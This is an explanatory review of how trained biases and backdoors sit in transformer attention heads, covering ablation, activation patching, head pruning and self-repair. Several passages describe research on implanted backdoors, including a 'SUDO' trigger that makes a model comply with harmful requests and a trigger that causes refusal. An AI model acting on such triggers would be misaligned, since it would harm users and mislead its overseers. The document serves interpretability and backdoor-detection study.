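# Where trained behavioural biases sit in transformer attention heads, and how pruning affects them

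## What are attention heads, trained biases and pruning?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all use the transformer architecture, a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to move information between tokens, then uses a feed-forward network (or MLP) to process each token separately. The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel.

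Training can leave a model with a systematic tendency in its answers, such as a stereotype about a nationality, a habit of giving bad advice or a fixed reply to a trigger phrase. Researchers remove heads from such models to find out which ones the tendency depends on and how many they can remove without eliminating it. Permanently removing a head is called pruning. Most of these experiments use open models with about ten billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not hold for much larger ones.

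### Heads and the residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that suits the study of single heads. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which is the starting value of that token's residual stream. Each attention and feed-forward layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

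Inside a head, each token has query, key and value vectors, all computed from the residual stream. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors. The result is often only 64 or 128 numbers long, so the head multiplies it by its own block of a larger output matrix to bring it up to the length of the residual stream.

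Textbooks usually present this last step differently: the layer joins the results $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of all $n$ heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by the whole output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two descriptions are equivalent:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_1 + W_O^{2} r_2 + \dots + W_O^{n} r_n$$

Here $W_O^{h}$ is the block of columns that belongs to head $h$, so an attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition for Llama and Qwen models. The stream after a layer equals the stream before it, plus one term for each head, plus the output of the feed-forward layer.

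In a small example, the residual stream has only two numbers, which are (1, 1) before the layer, and each of the layer's two heads has a single number as its result. Head 1 has the result 2 and the block (1, 3), so it adds 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6) to the stream. Head 2 has the result 4 and the block (0.5, −1), so it adds (2, −4). The feed-forward layer has a single neuron, which subtracts the second number in the stream from the first, replaces a negative answer with zero, and adds its output to the first number.

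| Heads left in | Attention layer adds | Stream after attention | Neuron adds | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (4, 2) | (5, 3) | 2 | (7, 3) |
| Head 1 only | (2, 6) | (3, 7) | 0 | (3, 7) |
| Head 2 only | (2, −4) | (3, −3) | 6 | (9, −3) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

Zeroing head 2 subtracts exactly its own term, (2, −4), from the attention layer's output and leaves head 1's term unchanged. But the final stream loses (4, −4), because the neuron receives a different input and its output drops to zero. The effects of removing each head on the final stream also don't add up. Removing head 2 alone changes the stream by (4, −4) and removing head 1 alone changes it by (−2, 6), which sum to (2, 2), but removing both changes it by (6, 2).

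In a real model, such differences can grow or shrink over dozens of further layers, and the later heads compute their queries and keys from the altered stream. Kadem and Zheng (2026) add in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that normalisation steps couple the components further and that later components sometimes make up for a missing one.

### Three origins of a trained bias

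A trained bias, or trait, is a systematic tendency in a model's outputs that training put there and that a behavioural test can score. The term is wider than prejudice: a model that always refuses when it sees a certain phrase has a trained bias in this sense. (It has nothing to do with the constants, also called biases, that some network layers add to their outputs.)

Some biases come from pre-training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) divides a model's development into pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and match human preferences. The pre-training text contains stereotypes, and the model learns them too. *Bias A-head?* (2023) is an early attempt to locate such stereotypes in heads that nobody had deliberately biased. Its tests compare a sentence such as "women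 are emotional" with the same sentence about men and measure how much each head's attention to the stereotypical word changes. These biases have no natural zero to measure from, because no earlier version of the model has the same language ability without the stereotype.

Ordinary post-training can also add biases. The usual example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences can become sycophantic without any developer intending it. The pretrained model is available for comparison, but it is a poor baseline because it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

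Researchers implant the remaining biases deliberately. A model organism is a model trained to have a known unwanted trait so that researchers can test methods on it. A backdoor is a trait that shows only when the input contains a trigger. Yu and colleagues implanted three kinds of backdoor by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with poisoned examples amounting to a tenth of the clean ones. A trigger sentence made the model classify world news as sport, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request made it refuse, and the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests. Much of the evidence about heads comes from implanted traits because researchers have the model from just before the fine-tuning, know what the training data contained and can measure the change directly. However, a bias learned from ordinary text may not sit in the network in the same way.

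### Which weights fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning retrains every parameter, which becomes costly for large models. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, a layer that used to compute $\theta_0 x$ from its input $x$ now computes

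$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

If $\theta_0$ is a $k \times d$ matrix, then $\theta_B$ is $k \times r$ and $\theta_A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. Usually $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. With a rank of 16, which Yu and colleagues used, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in the original matrix. After training, the product $\theta_B \theta_A$ can be added to $\theta_0$, and the merged model runs exactly like an ordinary one.

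Even a rank-one LoRA update to the attention output matrix $W_O$ can alter every head in the layer. The matrix $\theta_A$ splits into one block of columns per head, just as $W_O$ does, and each head's block of $W_O$ receives its own change. The use of LoRA alone therefore gives no reason to expect the resulting bias to depend on only a few heads.

Training can also add a bias without changing any head's weights. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) added one new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding and unembedding vectors. They trained on 500 short paragraphs, written by an OpenAI model, that expressed a stereotype about the people of a country, with the new token in place of the country's name. Afterwards the model associated the token with the stereotype. When given a token trained on "always late" and asked for a news headline, it wrote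 one attributing low productivity to people arriving late for work.

Head weights would be identical before and after this training. Yet heads must still take part in the behaviour, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Whatever the new embedding contains can reach the later words of an answer only through heads. Other methods change other parts of the network. BadEdit, an earlier attack that Yu and colleagues describe, writes a backdoor into feed-forward modules. The weights that store a bias can thus be in a different part of the network from the heads that bring it to the output. An experiment that removes heads finds the heads the behaviour passes through, regardless of where training made its changes.

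### Ablation, activation patching and head pruning

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output during a run and observes what changes. Islam and colleagues use zero ablation, which multiplies the head's contribution to the residual stream by zero. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of feeding later layers values that never occur in normal use.

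Activation patching copies a component's output from one run, or one model, into another. It needs a contrast, such as a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions, noising and denoising. Noising copies an output from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Denoising copies an output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

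The two directions can pick out different heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains the point with logic gates. Suppose a behaviour appears only when heads A and B both supply a signal. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising one of them restores nothing, because the other is still missing. If a signal from either head is enough, noising one does nothing and denoising one restores the behaviour. (A figure caption in the review attaches the words "necessary" and "sufficient" the other way round, so it pays to check which direction an experiment used before relying on its label.)

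Zero ablation needs no second prompt. For that reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, offers it as a separate mode, with the caution that zeros can push a network outside its normal range. Yu and colleagues combine the techniques in their work on backdoors. They take a head's average activation on triggered inputs and substitute it into runs on clean inputs to see whether it moves the model towards the backdoor output. They then ablate the highest-scoring heads as a check.

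Head pruning permanently removes a head, either by masking it or by deleting its weights. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) prunes a head by setting its output to zero before the layer joins the heads together, which is the same as cutting the head's inputs to the output matrix. On a single run, this gives the same numbers as zero ablation, but a pruned head stays absent for every token of every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the bias. Deleting its weights can also save memory. Authors use the two terms loosely. For example, Nguyen and colleagues choose different heads to "prune" for each question, which is ablation by the definition above.

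### What counts as one head

In the original multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many current models instead use grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced to speed up text generation. It divides a layer's query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. With one group per head, this is the same as multi-head attention, and with a single group for the whole layer, it is the older multi-query attention.

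Each query head still has its own queries, and so its own attention weights, as well as its own block of the output matrix. The output is therefore still a sum over query heads, and "head" in pruning experiments normally means a query head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also treats each query head separately in a small Qwen model, repeating the shared key and value weights for each query head that uses them.

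The experiments repeatedly use two models. Their layer and head counts come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and each total is the number of layers multiplied by the number of heads per layer.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 784 |
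| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1,024 |

Seven query heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B, and four do in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking one query head leaves the keys and values intact for the other heads in its group. Deleting a shared key-value head would disable the whole group, so a program that prunes single heads has to keep the shared weights until it has removed every query head in the group.

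### Necessary heads and dispensable heads

Suppose a researcher removes 24 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and a trained bias disappears. The bias depended on at least one of those 24 heads, and perhaps on all of them. It may also depend on many of the other 760, and the only way to find out is to remove those too.

Researchers can test whether a few heads are necessary for a bias by removing them and checking whether the bias is lost. They can test whether the remaining heads are dispensable by keeping those few, removing others, and checking whether the bias survives. A set of heads can pass either test and fail the other. Kadem and Zheng describe two matching criteria, which they credit to Jacovi and Goldberg. Comprehensiveness requires that removing the components identified as important does substantial damage, and sufficiency requires that removing the supposedly unimportant ones does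 little.

Redundancy complicates both tests. If heads A and B do the same job, removing either one alone has almost no effect, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will class both as dispensable. But removing both together may eliminate the bias. Finding 760 heads that are each harmless to remove alone is therefore weak evidence that all 760 can be removed at once.

A model that has lost most of its heads may no longer produce readable text. If its output is gibberish, the absence of a stereotype is weak evidence about which heads carried it. Testing whether a bias depends on certain heads therefore requires measuring both the bias and the model's general ability with those heads removed.

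## How many attention heads can a transformer lose, and why does it keep working?

Transformers can often lose a large share of their attention heads with little effect on ordinary abilities such as translating or predicting the next word. It is therefore not surprising by itself when a bias survives the loss of a fifth of the heads. To tell whether a bias depends on unusually few or unusually many heads, researchers need to know how the same removals affect the model's other abilities.

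### The first pruning experiments

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned two trained models without retraining them. One translated English into French and had 288 heads, with six layers of 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation to the source. The other was BERT, a 144-head model that analyses text rather than writing it, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, which was 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it.

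In the first experiment, researchers removed one head at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 heads that attend within the source sentence, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing four of those improved it. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and no single removal changed the score by more than 0.53.

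Next they cut one layer at a time down to a single head, leaving the other layers whole. BERT's performance did not drop significantly for any of its 12 layers. When they chose the remaining head using separate data, half of the translation model's layers also showed no significant loss. But cutting the last layer that attends back to the source sentence down to one head lowered the model's score by 18.89 BLEU points.

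Neither experiment shows how many heads can be removed at once. To find out, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by a gradient score, which estimates how much the model's error changes when a head's mask changes slightly, and removed the lowest-ranked tenth at each step. The translation model kept its quality until it had lost about 20 per cent of its heads, and BERT until it had lost about 40 per cent, roughly 58 heads in both cases. Performance then dropped sharply. These limits are approximate because the steps were large and the researchers judged from the curve whether a loss was noticeable.

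The limit also depended on the task and the kind of attention. BERT could lose up to 60 per cent of its heads when fine-tuned to classify sentiment, and 50 per cent when fine-tuned to judge grammar or recognise paraphrases. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with only a fifth of the heads left in either form of self-attention, but removing more than 60 per cent of the heads the decoder uses to attend to the source ruined its translations.

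Voita and colleagues studied translation models in the same year, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Michel and colleagues describe their method as tracing credit for the output back through the network to find important heads, then checking whether those heads attended to neighbouring positions, rare words or grammatically related words. To choose which heads to prune, Voita and colleagues trained the mask variables by gradient descent, so the decision to prune one head could take account of the others. They concluded, in the paper's subtitle, that "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned".

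### Decoder language models

Current chat models are decoders, with no separate encoder for the input. GPT-2 XL, an early decoder with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200 heads. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, zeroed 729 of them, about 61 per cent, and the model became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, falling by 0.92. However, Chowdhury had used the same benchmark to identify the redundant heads, so the improvement may not carry over to other text. The pruned model also reproduced 91.5 per cent fewer of the memorised training passages in the test. The share of heads a model can lose therefore depends on which ability is measured.

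Some removals appear to improve reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed single heads in four layers of four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and gave each altered model 500 competition mathematics problems. Many removals did no harm, and removing one head in layer 15 of the smallest model raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16 per cent. But in three of the models, removing head 3 of the first layer brought accuracy close to zero.

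The gains are weaker evidence than the collapse. The researchers tried many heads and highlighted the best result for each subject, measured on the same problems they used to pick it. The 500 problems cover seven subjects, or about 70 each, so a few lucky answers can produce a visible gain. The full results for layer 21 of the smallest model suggest that this happened. The intact model solved 49 per cent of the geometry problems, and removing any one of the layer's 12 heads either left accuracy unchanged or raised it, to as much as 61 per cent. The intact model probably did unusually badly on this small set of problems, since it is unlikely that nearly every head in a layer makes geometry worse. In number theory, where the intact model scored 89 per cent, eight of the same 12 removals lowered accuracy.

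Studies that prune heads to reduce computation usually remove many at once. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed heads mainly from the later layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and rescaled the token vectors to compensate. Across 27 datasets, their method did better than earlier ones that pruned heads regardless of depth, especially on text generation. Percentages from such studies are not always comparable with those from 2019, because what counts as one removal may differ. For instance, the method in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key-value head together with every query head that uses it, which in Qwen2.5-7B would mean seven query heads at a time.

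Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested a narrower ability, continuing a repeated sequence. The heads responsible are well known. These induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Wang gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. A model can't predict the random tokens in the first block, but it can copy them in the second. The induction gain is the drop in prediction error between the two blocks. In GPT-2, the error fell from 12.61 to 0.21, a gain of 12.40.

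Wang selected the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token to be copied and replaced their outputs with averages. He did the same to a larger group of heads he had identified from the weights alone. Heads belong to the same group when some write to the residual stream in directions that match those others read. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal destroyed. The last column gives the median for five random groups of the same size, drawn from outside the identified group.

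| Model | Five induction heads | Heads in larger group | Whole group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(A figure above 100 per cent means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

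Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain. The highest figure comes from GPT-Neo, where removing 32 random heads was just as damaging, so Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the identified group of 443 heads, 43 per cent of the model's total, destroyed 97.1 per cent of the gain, while removing 443 random heads from outside that group destroyed only 2.9 per cent.

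### Unused heads and duplicated work

When removing a head does no harm, the simplest explanation is that the head was doing almost nothing. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to gather must still attend to some tokens. It can put its weight on tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, so that it adds little to the residual stream. For this reason, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) scores heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights.

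A head can also be inactive on one kind of text and useful on another. The same paper describes earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who zeroed single heads in Llama-2-7B and found that the effect could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. This may partly explain why so many heads in GPT-2 XL looked redundant on Wikipedia text. It also makes a trained bias harder to find, because a head that is active only on inputs that trigger the bias would look unused on general text.

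Unimportant heads seem to emerge during training. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment after each pass through the training data of a smaller German–English translation model. After the first two passes, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40 per cent of its heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of its score.

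Other heads are active but duplicate another head's work. Duplication could explain why GPT-2-large lost so little when Wang removed five of its 720 heads, all induction heads, since many more of its heads may copy tokens. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-2.8B has even more heads and lost 41.3 per cent. The remaining heads may also change what they do after a removal, which researchers call self-repair.

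### Measuring self-repair

To detect self-repair, researchers compare what a head contributes directly with what the model loses when the head is gone. The direct effect of a head is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without passing through any later head or feed-forward layer. Researchers can calculate it because the residual stream is a sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

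$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablation takes that contribution away, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later parts of the model have made up for 60 per cent of the loss.

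Earlier studies had found self-repair on narrow tasks or after the removal of whole layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for it on ordinary text. They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, one head at a time, over a million tokens. They ran similar tests on other models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model, but the repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the repair more than made up for the missing head, so the prediction improved.

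Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head in the last layer, with no later component to react, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

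Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, rather than −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Across many layers of the models, normalisation offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The researchers consider this figure only a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

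Zero ablation strengthens this side effect. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zeroing the output raised the scale every time, while replacing it with output from other text raised the scale 90.66 per cent of the time. Some of a pruned model's resilience may therefore come from its normalisation step rather than from another head performing the same function.

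Another part of the repair comes from later neurons in the feed-forward layers, some of which partly cancel the output of earlier heads. This is called erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. But the neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

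All these measurements concern effects on the next token's logit. A head that influences a bias by changing what later heads attend to may have almost no direct effect on that logit, and Rushing and Nanda caution that the mechanisms they describe may not extend to such cases.

### Backups and counterweights

The term self-repair suggests that a spare component switches on when another fails. In the standard example, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a few heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers remove them, other heads contribute more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the direct contribution of one backup head rose from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

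Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a spare component that switches on. They argue that removing a component compares only two states, present and absent, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Using pairs of true and false statements, they found one or two neurons in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that carried more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They changed those neurons' values in steps, from their values on one statement towards their values on its opposite, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

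As the signal weakened, the contributions of later components changed almost in a straight line. A backup that switches on would have contributed a constant amount until the signal was nearly gone, then changed abruptly. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. On this account, removing the main neurons reduces opposition that was already there.

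The evidence is stronger for neurons than for heads. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In a smaller test on the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately on the name task, in which certain heads routinely lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to produce. When the researchers removed the ten most important copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, larger contributions from the other heads and feed-forward layers for 0.51,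 and normalisation for nearly all the rest.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, after removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a net loss of about 0.38. One reason is that the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to release.

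This seems to conflict with Wang's results, where removing five induction heads barely affected the two larger GPT-2 models. However, Wang removed the same number of heads from each model, and those five may have contributed less to copying in the larger ones. Gupta and colleagues held the lost contribution constant, so their study compares repair better, although it covers only one task. If the pattern is general, experiments on small models will overstate how well larger ones withstand the loss of important heads.

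### Why the effects of single heads don't add up

Erasure can make two important heads each look dispensable. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron subtracts any of their total above 2.1. Removing one head lowers their net contribution only from 2.1 to 2, but removing both lowers it to 0.

| Heads left in | Heads add | Neuron subtracts | Logit | Change |
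|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | |
| A only | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| B only | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.1 |

Removing either head alone causes a drop of 0.1, but removing both causes a drop of 2.1, far more than the 0.2 obtained by adding the single effects. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair after removing A is −0.1 − (−2.0) = 1.9, exactly the amount the neuron no longer subtracts. A gradient score calculated in the intact model would miss both heads entirely, because the neuron cancels any small change in either.

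Wang found the same pattern in GPT-2 when he divided the group of 30 heads into parts. One head outside the five induction heads attends to the previous token and supplies them with information. Removing it alone destroyed 1.9 per cent of the induction gain, and removing the 24 others in the group destroyed 13.5 per cent. Added together, these come to 15.4 per cent, but removing all 25 heads at once destroyed 72.9 per cent. None of five random sets of 25 heads, drawn from the same layers, destroyed more than 3.5 per cent. (The 13.5 per cent is less certain, since one random set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1 per cent.)

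The effects of removing sets of heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. Removing the five induction heads eliminated 60.8 per cent of the gain, and removing the other 25 eliminated 72.9 per cent. These figures total 133.7 per cent, but removing all 30 heads eliminated only 94.7 per cent. When two sets of heads are both necessary for the same result, removing either one causes much of the damage, so adding the two figures counts that damage twice.

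Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone can therefore lead to mistakes early in pruning. In the example above, A and B would both rank near the bottom, so a program that removed the lowest-ranked heads first would soon remove both. Michel and colleagues tried this ranking and found that performance held up better when they used the gradient score instead. Recalculating the scores after every removal avoids the mistake in the example, because the effect of removing B rises from 0.1 to 2.0 once A is gone.

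## How are the heads that carry a behaviour found?

Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, so there are $2^{784}$ possible sets of heads to remove, too many to test. Researchers usually give each head a score that estimates how much it contributes to the behaviour, and start with the highest-scoring heads. Scoring methods differ in what they measure and how often they run the model, and they can rank the same heads differently. Some methods instead search for a whole set of heads at once.

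### Removing one head at a time

The most direct way to score a head is to remove it and measure the behaviour again. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* to find heads that contribute to social bias. They used sets of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. The model continues each prompt, and a classifier rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The bias is the sum of the distances between each group's rating and the average. In a simplified example, if the continuation about a trans father has a toxicity of 0.6 and the one about a gay father has 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

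Each head $h$ then receives a leave-one-out score:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias with } h - \text{bias without } h$$

If the bias is 0.20 in the intact model and 0.17 without a certain head, that head scores 0.03. A positive score means the head makes the model more biased.

Pruning by this score alone could ruin the model, so Zayed and colleagues calculate a second score in the same way from perplexity on Wikipedia text. Useful heads have negative perplexity scores because the model predicts text better with them. They protect a fixed share of heads with the lowest perplexity scores (30 per cent in five of their six models), then prune the others in order of bias score, highest first.

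This method needs one measurement for the intact model and one for each head. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, report that measuring the bias and perplexity of Llama-2-7B once takes about 13 minutes on a single GPU. At that rate, scoring all 1,024 of its heads would take more than nine days. (Their description of Zayed and colleagues' method sorts the perplexity scores in the opposite order, which would protect the least useful heads.)

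Leave-one-out scores also depend on the test data. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on two datasets for the same task. The effects on the two datasets correlated above 0.5, so a head's importance on one dataset only partly carried over to the other. Zayed and colleagues concede that the scores of single heads don't add up to the effect of removing those heads together.

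### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning estimates the effect of removing every head without actually removing any. It measures how fast the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as a head's mask $\xi_h$ moves away from 1, its value in the intact model:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

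where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over examples. The second form shows how to calculate the score. One forward run gives every head's output, one backward pass gives the matching gradients, and the score is the size of their dot product. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others could average out to zero.

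The absolute value also hides whether a head raises or lowers the loss. To find heads that increase a bias, the sign matters, so *Bias A-head?* keeps it and replaces the loss with a measure of stereotyping, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT compares the vectors that the model's last layer produces for different words. For a word $w$ such as "emotional", $s(w)$ is its average cosine similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words. If $X$ is a set of words stereotypically linked with women and $Y$ a set linked with men, then

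$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAT}} = \frac{\left|\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\right|}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}, \qquad b_h = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAT}}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

A SEAT score of zero means the two sets have the same average association with gender. The experiments used 222 pairs of gendered words and 84 stereotyped words, with vectors taken from news commentary. If $b_h$ is positive, removing the head should reduce the measured stereotype, so $b_h$ is a quick estimate of the leave-one-out score.

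The estimate is exact only if the bias changes linearly as the mask goes from 1 to 0. Suppose the bias stays at 1 until the mask falls below 0.25 and then drops steadily to 0. Removing the head would then eliminate the bias, but the gradient at a mask of 1 is zero.

Gradients also require a measure that changes smoothly. The toxicity of generated text changes in jumps because the model outputs discrete tokens, so researchers need a substitute such as SEAT. However, Zayed and colleagues cite earlier evidence that associations between word vectors don't consistently match a model's bias in actual tasks, so a head with a high SEAT gradient may have little effect on what the model writes.

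### Calculating what a head adds to the answer

Direct logit attribution scores each head by its direct effect on the logits of particular answers. Islam and colleagues applied it to the models they had implanted with national stereotypes using a new token. For each stereotype, they used GPT-4o to help create 100 questions, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. For example, when asked how people from a country behave on the road, the model answers "aggressive" if the trained token stands for the country and "Friendly locals" if the country is Switzerland.

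In the notation used earlier, head $h$ adds the vector $W_O^h r_h$ to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives the head's contribution to every token's logit. The score is its contribution to the biased answer $y_b$ minus its contribution to the unbiased answer $y_u$, on the question that contains the trained token:

$$\Delta\text{logit}_h = \left(U W_O^h r_h\right)[y_b] - \left(U W_O^h r_h\right)[y_u]$$

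If a head adds 0.8 to the logit of "aggressive" and 0.3 to that of "Friendly", its score is the difference, 0.5. Scoring every head takes one forward pass per question and no backward pass.

The calculation covers only the direct path from the head to the output. A head that gathers information for a later head may score zero even if the answer depends on it. A head can also score highly when a later neuron cancels its contribution. The formula omits the normalisation before the unembedding, so the scores are not exact shares of the final logit.

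Islam and colleagues score heads using only the first token of each answer. This works for "aggressive" against "Friendly", but "always late" and "always punctual" start with the same token, so every head would score zero. They use one fixed biased answer for each stereotype to keep the first token consistent.

### Copying a head's output from another run

Some trained behaviours produce a long reply rather than a single telling word. Yu and colleagues score heads for such behaviours with the patching method introduced earlier. They average each head's output at the last token of triggered prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_h$, and substitute it into a run on a clean prompt $x$. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the backdoor reply $y'$:

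$$\text{CIE}(h) = P(y' \mid x,\, a_h = \bar{a}_h)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

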